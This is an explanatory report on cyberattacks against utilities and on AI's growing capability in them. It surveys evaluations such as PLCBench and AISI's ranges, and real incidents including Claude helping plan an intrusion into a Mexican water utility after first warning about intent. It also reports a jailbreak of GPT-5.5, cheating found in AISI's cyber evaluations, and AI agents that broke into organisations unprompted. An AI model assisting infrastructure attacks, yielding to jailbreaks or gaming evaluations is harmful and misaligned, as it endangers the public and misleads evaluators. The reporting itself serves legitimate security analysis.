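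To restore automatic control, staff need a copy of each controller's program that the intruder couldn't reach, which in practice means an offline copy. They also need to know that the copy is clean, because a backup made after the attacker altered the program would restore the attacker's version. At least one organisation in the July attacks found altered programs after noticing discrepancies at several sites. If the attacker has ruined the device, the utility needs a spare, and manufacturers no longer sell many older models.

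### Restarting a grid

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a complete blackout, operators therefore begin with a "black start", using stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. These stations then send power to larger ones, and operators reconnect customers in small blocks. If they add too much demand at once, the grid's frequency falls and the generators disconnect again. Operators must also synchronise separate areas before joining them, because connecting them out of step can damage generators, as the Aurora test showed.

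Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in less than a day after the 2025 blackout, but their operators could trust their instruments. After a cyberattack, operators' screens might show false readings and the intruder might still be in the network. In November 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had utility engineers practise for this on Plum Island, New York, where they restarted a small isolated grid while a team of hackers attacked it.

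A black start works only if the heavy equipment is intact. Large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near cities, are the hardest part to replace. They can weigh several hundred tons, and manufacturers build most of them for a particular site. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a transformer at about 120 weeks in 2024, up from about 50 in 2021. Operators can usually route power around a lost transformer. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California, and the utility avoided a major blackout, although repairs took 27 days. Losing many at once could mean rationing electricity for months or longer.

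No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer. To destroy one, an attacker would have to overload it or cause a fault, and also stop the protective relays from disconnecting it. American utilities share some spares. In a 2012 test, the government and industry moved an emergency transformer from St. Louis to Houston and had it running within a week. A few spares would help after an attack on one or two substations, but not on dozens.

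### Who has to do what

The law is much stricter for the American grid than for American water.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grid standards | Owners and operators of high-voltage lines and larger power plants | Controlled access, protected networks, training, recovery plans | Audits, and fines that can exceed $1 million a day |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations, including energy and water suppliers | Risk management, backups, supplier security, a first warning within 24 hours of a serious incident | For the most important organisations, maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover |
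| US drinking water law | Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment and an emergency plan, reviewed every five years | Utilities certify themselves; EPA inspects some |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, writes the grid standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In June 2025 FERC approved a new standard that requires monitoring inside the networks of the more important sites, with deadlines starting in 2028. The standards mostly don't cover the local lines that deliver power to homes.

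NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country has to put it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they hadn't finished. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the rules. Censys found that Europe's share of the world's exposed industrial hosts fell from 36.5 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in early 2026. It mentions NIS2 as a possible reason. France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85 per cent of the decline. Italy and Belgium had passed their laws by the deadline, but France's parliament was still debating its bill at the end of 2025, so the directive probably isn't the whole explanation.

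American water utilities' duties are mainly paperwork, which many haven't done. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) cites a 2024 EPA notice reporting that more than 70 per cent of the systems inspected since September 2023 had violated basic requirements. About 81 per cent of community systems are too small for the requirements to apply, although they serve only 7 per cent of customers. Braham, with about 1,700 people, is well below the size limit.

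EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to check the security of operational technology during sanitary surveys, the on-site inspections of water systems that they already conducted. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and two associations of water utilities challenged the requirement in court. They argued that EPA had skipped the required procedure and that the law on sanitary surveys didn't cover cybersecurity. The court suspended the requirement in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

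By late August 2026 EPA had not replaced it. The House Science Committee's *Science to Secure U.S. Water Systems from Cyber Threats* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in May, calls EPA's authority to require security measures "neither explicit nor comprehensive". Several bills before Congress would offer grants or training. Several water associations support a separate proposal for a standards body like NERC, under EPA oversight. The Congressional Research Service notes a risk in this proposal, since a central collection of utilities' weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker. It adds that an attack on electricity transmission could affect several states, while an attack on a water system would generally affect a single community, although some systems serve millions of people.

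### The utility with one IT worker

Officials emphasise basic security measures, and the July attacks support that advice. Cheek observes that the attackers didn't need a software flaw, because the controllers could be reached from the public internet. Disconnecting the controllers would have blocked that route, and a strong password would have made it much harder to use. It is harder to establish whether the same measures would stop most attacks. The full number of incidents is unknown because national reporting rules are still in development, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony from Congress's audit office (Hinchman, 2026).

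Critics reply that many utilities can't follow the advice. John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical water utility has "one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs". Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company that sells software for containing break-ins, said that small utilities need help to contain break-ins because they can't prevent them all. Hinchman, who has no such commercial interest, also describes staff shortages, old equipment and budgets that go first to keeping the water clean.

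The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. A town can change a password in minutes without a security team, but dividing a network and watching it around the clock takes specialists. Even disconnecting a controller creates work, because somebody then has to drive to the pump or install a secure gateway. Some large systems are vulnerable too. EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 water systems that each served at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them.

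Integrators, the outside contractors who set up operators' networks, may be the most efficient place to start. The FBI and EPA noticed that some victims had similar networks because integrators had set them up, which may have let the attackers repeat a method that worked. An integrator that corrects its standard design could protect many towns at once, including those with no IT staff. To share help among rural utilities, Tisdale (2026) proposed to Congress a federally funded programme of cyber "circuit riders" who would travel between them.

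Funding for this kind of help is uncertain. The administration's 2027 budget request, made before the July attacks, would cut CISA's work with utilities and other outside partners by about 65 per cent. After the attacks, the American Water Works Association, one of the two associations that had fought the 2023 requirement, asked Congress for more support (AWWA, 2026).

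## What can AI agents do to industrial controllers in tests?

In tests, AI agents have reached an industrial control system through a simulated network and used real controllers to push simulated processes out of their normal range. They often fail at both tasks, and the published tests leave out most of the defences that a well-run plant has.

### Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a range called Cooling Tower that models an attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the attack has seven steps. The AI starts with access to the network but must get through ordinary IT systems to reach the control system.

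In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish a simulated attack on industrial equipment run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT part, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got stuck there. Mythos Preview did better on AISI's other range, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks this attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

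The Cooling Tower result was out of date by the following month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10 to 60 per cent.

The test conditions favoured the AI. The networks had no defenders or security software, and the AI was not penalised for setting off alerts. But AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview's results were still improving near that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might do better.

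In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats reaches the goal by a shortcut the designers didn't intend, so a success doesn't always show the skill they wanted to measure.

### 240 attacks on real controllers

In PLCBench, published in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues connected the AI to the controller from the start and measured how far it got. They used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers. Each PLC ran four processes in turn: a water tank, a heater, a tank in which water level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four connected tanks. The PLCs were real, but a computer simulated the water and the heat, so the researchers could repeat the attacks without breaking anything.

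Each agent received the PLC's network address, a short description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings from the process. It didn't receive the control program or an explanation of what the PLC's stored values meant. It could take up to 100 actions within one hour. To reach the goal, it had to keep the process in the harmful condition for 30 consecutive seconds. The researchers scored the runs from network recordings and simulation data, and ignored what the agents claimed to have achieved.

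Before testing the agents, the researchers ran each combination of PLC and process for an hour to check that it operated normally without interference. They also used their own script to check that the goal was achievable. A broken test bench was therefore unlikely to explain an agent's failure.

Five models each attempted the 16 combinations three times. They reached the goal in 75 of the 240 runs, or 31.3 per cent.

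| Model | Maker | Runs that reached the goal, out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | OpenAI | 38 (79%) | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 15 (31%) | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | 9 (19%) | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 8 (17%) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 5 (10%) | 3 |

GPT 5.5 accounted for just over half of the successes. It succeeded at least once on each of the 16 combinations, but in all three attempts on only nine. Its successful runs typically took about 38 actions. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, or 19 per cent.

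### Where the agents got stuck

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 240 | – |
| Found the service through which the PLC communicates | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any value in the PLC | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for at least 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
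| Held the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Of the 165 runs that missed the goal, 98 ended before the agent had read anything from the PLC. Nearly all of these were on two of the four PLCs, where only 24 of 120 runs obtained any data, compared with 118 of 120 on the other two. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got data from the two difficult PLCs, while the other three models failed in all 72 of their attempts. Repeating the attack with one of those three models would probably have achieved nothing, but switching to a better model might have worked on the first attempt.

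To test whether an unusual PLC offers protection, Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software version that communicates in one widely supported way. In all 60 runs, the agents changed a value that the process depends on, and in 30 they reached the goal. An unfamiliar interface therefore slows an attack, but only until somebody works out how to communicate with that PLC. Other attackers can then reuse the method.

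In 137 of the 142 runs in which an agent could read data, it also changed a relevant value. The researchers had deliberately left the PLCs writable, so this rate doesn't apply to controllers whose owners restrict changes.

How often agents reached the goal after changing a relevant value depended on the process. They succeeded in 25 of 34 runs on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four connected tanks, where they had to raise the water level in one tank while keeping another within a normal-looking range.

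Results also depended heavily on the model. GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro disturbed the process in 20 of its 23 such runs but held the harmful condition in only five.

The agents succeeded more often when they had more information about the process. In 90 runs on the two easier PLCs, the researchers gave them extra readings, such as intermediate temperatures and the state of the control loop. The agents succeeded 57 times, compared with 38 in matching runs without the extra readings. An intruder in a real plant might get similar readings from the operators' screens or the database that stores the plant's measurements. Zhou and colleagues suggest that permission to see detailed data shouldn't automatically include permission to change anything.

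### Do attackers still need to understand the process?

Several specialists have argued that process knowledge is the hardest part of a precise attack. Zhou and colleagues think that attackers used to need this knowledge in advance, but that a capable agent can now recover some of it by trying things and watching the result. An agent can also correct itself during an attack. The malware in the 2016 Kyiv blackout couldn't correct its makers' mistake of writing the relays' addresses in the wrong order.

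GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, which supports this argument for small processes. But the agents already knew what they were attacking, such as a water tank, and could watch the level while they experimented. The largest process had four tanks and two pumps. A refinery has many more control loops, which affect one another, and an agent experimenting there could trip an alarm or shut the plant down before it learned much. Stuxnet's makers needed centrifuges to practise on partly because they wanted the damage to go unnoticed, which PLCBench did not require.

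The researchers also didn't test how a novice or an industrial engineer would do with the same tools and one hour, so we can't tell how much the AI adds to what a human attacker could do alone.

### What protection did the simulated processes have?

All four processes had automatic protection, but it was part of the program on the PLC the agent was attacking. If the heater got too hot, the program turned it off and started a fan. If a water tank got too full, the program closed the inlet and opened the drain. In the four-tank process, it stopped the pumps. These rules overrode ordinary commands.

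Zhou and colleagues describe no independent safety instrumented system. The protective rules relied on sensor readings stored in the PLC, so if an agent overwrote a reading, the rules would act on the false number. A separate sensor wired to a separate controller would still measure the true level.

The rules also left gaps. For the single tank and the heater, the researchers' threshold for harm came slightly before the point where the protection acted, so an agent could sometimes hold the process between the two. In the tank where level and temperature interact, the rule for high water lowered the level but did not adjust the heater. The researchers recommend closing such gaps by adding rules for dangerous combinations of readings.

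The harmful goals were also milder than an accident. None of the water-tank goals required an overflow, and the simulation didn't include damage to equipment. The 31.3 per cent is how often agents kept the system in a state that the researchers had defined as harmful, so it doesn't measure the chance of a burst tank or an injury.

### Reading files and operating devices

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested how well AI models understand modern electrical substations. Of its 81 tasks, 30 involve the files that describe a substation's equipment, 30 involve recordings of its network traffic, and 21 require the AI to operate an emulated device, which is software that behaves like a relay or other controller. For example, an AI might have to count the protective relays in a file or open a simulated circuit breaker.

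| Model | Files | Recorded traffic | Live device | Live device, with special tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 76.7% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 23.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Without special tools, four of the five models did much worse on the live device than on files. They lost track of what they had already done, or tried to change read-only values. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 sometimes repeated steps when the device returned an unfamiliar answer or none.

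The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the models tools that turn the industrial commands into simple functions. Every model improved on the live device, and GPT-5.1 solved nearly everything. Without the tools, the models could apparently work out what to do but had trouble putting it in a form the device would accept. The overall averages in Keppler and colleagues' text don't match those in their table, so the direction of the improvement is more certain than its size.

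This matches the PLCBench results, where agents failed most often at getting the PLC to communicate. A skilled person could build such tools once and share them, so the weakness protects a substation only until someone does so. GPT-5.1's median cost was three cents per attempt, and the median attempt took 25 seconds.

But CritBench has no physical process. A task that involves opening a breaker ends when the software records the breaker as open. On a real grid, staff could then close the breaker again, as crews did in western Ukraine in 2015.

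### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since released stronger models than those in these tests. On 3 September 2026 it announced GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step.

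Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In the assessment's main test, the AI has to break into real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
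| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

During the test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile phone. In a separate test of long, multi-stage attacks, its average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with OpenAI's description if "many well-protected systems" excludes the best-protected ones. The two descriptions would still give a plant owner quite different impressions, and Irregular's is more useful because it includes success rates. Astra also barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion (52 per cent against 51), which generally means avoiding detection or getting past security software.

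Neither assessment reports a test on industrial controllers. The results are still relevant because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 first got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, and Astra is best at finding flaws in ordinary software. Astra would probably get further through a plant's office network than those models did, but its scores don't show what it would do with the plant's controllers. AISI published its own evaluation of Astra in September, but it covered a different danger, unauthorised attacks in simulations.

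### Who could use these abilities?

The agents in PLCBench cooperated after being told that they were working in an authorised test. An attacker would have to deceive the model or get around its safeguards, which is sometimes possible. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request in their test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and it says Astra resists such methods much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

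An attacker can avoid the company's safeguards entirely by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. The maker can't monitor or withdraw private copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best such models in mid-2026 matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

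If that gap persists, an open-weight model could match the May version of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. AISI and its American counterpart later tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading US models.

Cost is a small obstacle. A full-length attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison.

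### From the test bench to a plant

The success rates for getting through a network (three of ten attempts) and controlling the process (38 of 48) can't be multiplied to give a 24 per cent chance of a complete attack. The two rates come from different models attacking different systems, and neither system had anyone defending it.

The six conditions for a cyber-physical attack by an AI show more clearly how far the tests go.

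| Condition | In the tests | In a defended plant |
|---|---|---|
| A network path | Complete in PLCBench; Cooling Tower starts inside the network | No direct route from the internet, and barriers between zones |
| Accepted commands | The PLCs accepted changes from any agent that could communicate with them | Firewalls may block changes from unapproved computers |
| Knowledge of the process | Agents learned enough about small processes by experimenting | Larger processes, and experiments may set off alarms |
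| Defeat of the protection layers | Only rules inside the attacked PLC | Operators, an isolated SIS, relief valves |
| A hazard at that moment | Always present in the simulation | Depends on what the plant is doing |
| Something that starts the attack | The researchers' instructions | A person, or an AI acting on its own |

An agent that raised the pressure in the earlier example's vessel and hid this from the operator would still have to get past an isolated safety instrumented system (SIS) and a relief valve. A better model would reach the vessel's controls more often, but it couldn't make the spring-loaded relief valve fail.

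The tests are much closer to conditions at a small utility that has left a controller open to the internet. An attacker there already has a network path to the controller, the process may be a single tank, and there may be no independent safety instrumented system (SIS). Human intruders have already disrupted some of these utilities without anything as capable as GPT 5.5, but an agent that takes under an hour could let fewer people attack more of them.

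A PLC's key switch would give such a utility little protection. The switch mainly prevents changes to the control program. Zhou and colleagues didn't allow their agents to make such changes, and GPT 5.5 still succeeded in 79 per cent of its runs. Removing the controller from the internet, or limiting which values a remote user can change, would restrict the route the agents used, although the researchers didn't test any defences.

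The ban on altering the program also gave the agents fewer options than a real attacker has. Intruders had loaded altered programs at an American site that summer. The scoring was strict for an attacker who only wants an outage. In 40 runs, an agent disturbed the process but was marked as failing because it didn't hold the harmful condition for 30 seconds. At a real waterworks, a disturbance like that might be enough to stop the pumps.

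## How have attackers used AI against real utilities?

Attackers have used commercial AI models against a water utility in Mexico. US agencies say attackers have also used them to write scripts for attacking industrial controllers in the United States. Nobody has reported a physical effect in either case. An attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 started fires, but it isn't clear whether AI was involved.

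| Case | What AI reportedly did | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, Mexico, January 2026 | Found a gateway near the control system and tried to log in | None found |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Wrote attack scripts | None reported |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Unknown | Fires, damaged equipment, spoiled food |

### The water utility in Monterrey

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker was inside the office network of the utility that provides water and drainage in the Monterrey area. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the same attacker also compromised 11 Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker seems to have been after data.

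Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and fix them when they failed, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. According to Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach*, the GPT models produced nearly 2,600 reports on files from 305 servers, and the attacker then fed those reports back into Claude.

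Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line script that it named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Dragos found that the script's 49 modules used only publicly available hacking techniques. But the speed impressed Dragos, because Claude had done days or weeks of programming in hours.

The attacker told Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. Claude classed the server as a valuable target because it was linked to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. The attacker hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

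The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. All the attempts failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or could see what the equipment was doing.

We don't know how much an attacker could have done with a correct password. Some gateways of this kind only pass readings to the office, while others also accept commands. Even an attacker who could send commands would have needed to know what each pump and valve did.

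### What the AI did and what the person did

Dragos advertises its full report on the incident by saying that an AI "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted" industrial control systems. But in its blog post, it writes that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt industrial systems, and that current models don't provide new abilities specific to such systems.

The blog post is closer to the evidence. A person chose the victims, told Claude to search the utility's network and decided what to do with the results. According to VentureBeat, that person also kept asking Claude what other systems to target, so Claude was doing more or less what the attacker wanted when it recommended the gateway. Its only unprompted contribution was to identify which machine on the office network led towards the pumps and explain why that mattered.

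That part did require some industrial knowledge, which apparently came from the model. Dragos' advertising says the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT), but the blog post says only that the attacker didn't demonstrate any, which is all that files on a server can show.

Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks, according to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that the attacker had claimed to be hunting for bugs as part of an authorised programme.

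Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI says it has also banned the attacker's accounts. The bans made no difference to the water utility, because the login attempts had already failed in January. They failed because the gateway's password wasn't on Claude's lists.

The attacker's files are good evidence of what the models produced, but what the attacker accomplished with them is harder to check. Gambit reported the theft of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. That dispute concerns other victims. Dragos' main finding about the utility is that the attempt failed, which a security company would have little reason to invent.

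### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A) that attackers were using AI to write scripts for the S7 series, a widely used family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The attackers used public scanning services to find controllers exposed to the internet, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory, including its control program.

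The agencies report that the attackers went beyond scanning and were already reading and writing data on controllers, perhaps to test what they could do. But the agencies judge that this was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They list equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences but report no case of either. By early December, no agency had publicly linked a physical effect to these scripts.

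The list of targeted device models includes safety controllers, which the Triton attackers also went after in Saudi Arabia. The scripts can reach these controllers only if the plant hasn't isolated them.

The agencies call the use of AI an evolution in attackers' capabilities, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". They give no measurements to support this. They also don't name the attackers, say how many sites were affected or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may be protecting their sources, but outsiders have to take the claim about AI on trust.

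The advice is mostly what utilities had heard before: find every controller, take it off the internet, install security fixes and set passwords.

### The refrigerators in France

On 11 and 12 October 2026, somebody changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. Changing these settings can do harm because they control how commercial refrigerators periodically melt the ice off their cooling coils, often with electric heaters. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

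The evidence that the attackers used AI is indirect. Researchers at Recorded Future, a US threat-intelligence company, track a group that probably belongs to the same unit. The group is better known as CyberAv3ngers, the name behind the 2023 message in Aliquippa. They found that the group now runs AI tools on its own servers, but they haven't independently connected those servers to the French attack.

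Ynet mentions another report of possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, but says nobody has shown that the model took part in the attacks. An Israeli specialist told NPR he thought AI had helped the attackers quickly learn how to disrupt refrigeration. He may be right, but they could also have learned this from manuals.

Now that the group uses its own servers, it can presumably switch to another company's AI model if one company closes its account. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to Iranian hackers, who had used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment and develop code. According to Ynet, Recorded Future has since seen signs that the group uses LiteLLM, an open-source program that gives access to several companies' models through one interface.

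Recorded Future also looked for servers running ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that can break into networks with little human help. It found 2,978, twice as many as a month earlier, according to IntelFusions. The count doesn't show what people are doing with the tool, and some of the servers may belong to researchers.

### Is AI replacing industrial expertise?

Many more criminals know how to break into an office network than know what a lift station does. Dragos thinks AI will lead some of them to target industrial equipment they would otherwise have ignored. If so, AI is removing the attackers' lack of expertise that has protected utilities for decades.

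Tests by security companies support the same conclusion. Researchers at the industrial security company Claroty used AI to reproduce about six months of their work on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, Ynet reports. However, the researchers already knew there was something to find and could tell when the AI had found it. Another company, Frenos, got workable plans for attacking water and power systems from three leading models in about 90 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker wouldn't have.

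Others see familiar attacks happening faster. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer argues that every confirmed incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility began with a basic security lapse, such as a shared password or a remote login left on, and that attackers now try the same weaknesses faster. "Every" is too strong, because the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has also exploited software flaws to get into infrastructure networks. But default passwords and exposed controllers do explain most of the American cases.

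Some of the companies warning about these attacks sell defenses against them, which complicates the argument. Dragos concludes from Monterrey that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that plants need monitoring inside their OT networks, which is what Dragos sells. The federal advisory lists Dragos and Claroty among its examples of suitable monitoring products, with a disclaimer that this isn't an endorsement. Gary Barlet of Illumio, which also sells security software, was quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* as saying that pitting a small utility against automated attacks "simply isn't a fair fight".

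This doesn't make them wrong. Dragos warned readers against hype, even though a scarier blog post could have brought it more sales. WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security information, has less to gain from alarm and reached a similar view. Its *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* concludes that AI-enabled attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that they already make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

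So far the known cases fit the "faster" explanation better. "Industrial expertise" includes at least two kinds of knowledge. One is knowing which computer leads to the equipment, which Claude supplied in Monterrey. The other is knowing how a command will affect the water, heat or pressure. Claude never got far enough in Monterrey to need this, and the federal agencies don't describe anybody using AI for it. In laboratory tests, AI agents have worked out how small processes behave by experimenting, but there is no confirmed case of an attacker relying on AI for this at a working plant.

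That is little reassurance for a small waterworks, because stopping a pump takes very little expertise. The French attack is a more useful warning, because it may have required only one fact about refrigerators, which the attackers could then use at 700 shops. If AI can supply one such fact about each of many kinds of equipment, attackers could do a lot of scattered damage without understanding how a refinery works. *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that these hackers have already moved from one manufacturer's equipment to several. AI might have made that easier, but a human team can also learn a second brand without it.

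### Can defenders use the same models?

AI can help defenders, and the best published results are for finding and repairing flaws in software. In August 2025, the Pentagon's DARPA held the final of a two-year competition. Seven teams built AI systems, with help from commercial language models, and ran them on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. An average task cost about $150.

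A fix for a software flaw only helps once somebody installs it, which happens late in industrial systems. In the meantime, an attacker with the same AI model as the defenders can exploit the flaw. If the manufacturer of an old controller no longer issues fixes, finding another flaw in it mainly helps attackers.

Defenders are more likely to notice an intruder who is in a hurry. Hundreds of failed logins are easy to detect if anybody is looking. The federal agencies recommend watching for connections that look like automated scripts rather than human operators, and for changes that don't match a work order. Software can do this without a language model, though a model might help a utility's only IT worker understand an alert. There is little public evidence yet of how well that works at a real utility.

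For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at small utilities with exposed controllers. Attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, while the utility still has to send someone to the pumping station to disconnect a modem. It is much harder to judge which side benefits more at a large plant with isolated safety systems and a security team, because the defenders can use the models too and attackers still have to overcome physical safeguards such as relief valves.

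## Could an AI cause such harm without a human attacker?

An AI driving a test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and there was no attacker. AI also controls some industrial equipment directly, and the companies involved have announced no accidents. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations although nobody had told them to, but there is no public evidence that any of them changed a physical process. There is no known case of an AI attacking infrastructure out of its own hostility.

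### A chemical plant in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. One column at a Japanese plant owned by the chemical company JSR separated two liquids with similar boiling points, and rain or snow could upset the balance. The usual control formula didn't work well enough, so experienced operators set some of the valves by hand. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that an AI did this work for 35 days, starting on 17 January 2022.

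The AI learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a score, called a reward, for the results. It trained on a simulation of the plant because trial and error on a real column would be dangerous. Engineers then checked how it would have responded to past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Next they gave it live readings while veteran operators judged its instructions, and they connected it to the valves only after that. The project took 18 months.

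The AI took over the operator's control of the valve, sending its commands through the plant's existing control system. The interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and the companies planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and after almost a year the plant adopted the AI permanently. According to Yokogawa (2023), it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, kept working after engineers modified the plant, and caused no observed problems. This is the seller's account, though it's plausible. A year is too short to show much about rare accidents. A controller that caused one accident every ten years on average would have about a 90 per cent chance of running for a year without one.

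A later project involves a more dangerous process, the removal of acid gas at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several of its AI programs now directly control this process. Acid gas typically includes hydrogen sulfide, the poisonous gas that investigators feared the Triton attackers might release elsewhere in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa introduced the AI in three phases and again kept the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used about 5 per cent less electricity and 10 to 15 per cent less steam, but the company announced these figures before the detailed evaluation was finished.

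Yokogawa calls these programs "AI agents", although they have little in common with the language models that attackers used in Monterrey. They read sensors and set controls. They can't write a message or try passwords on another computer, so they can do damage only through the equipment engineers have connected to them.

### Cooling data centres and offices

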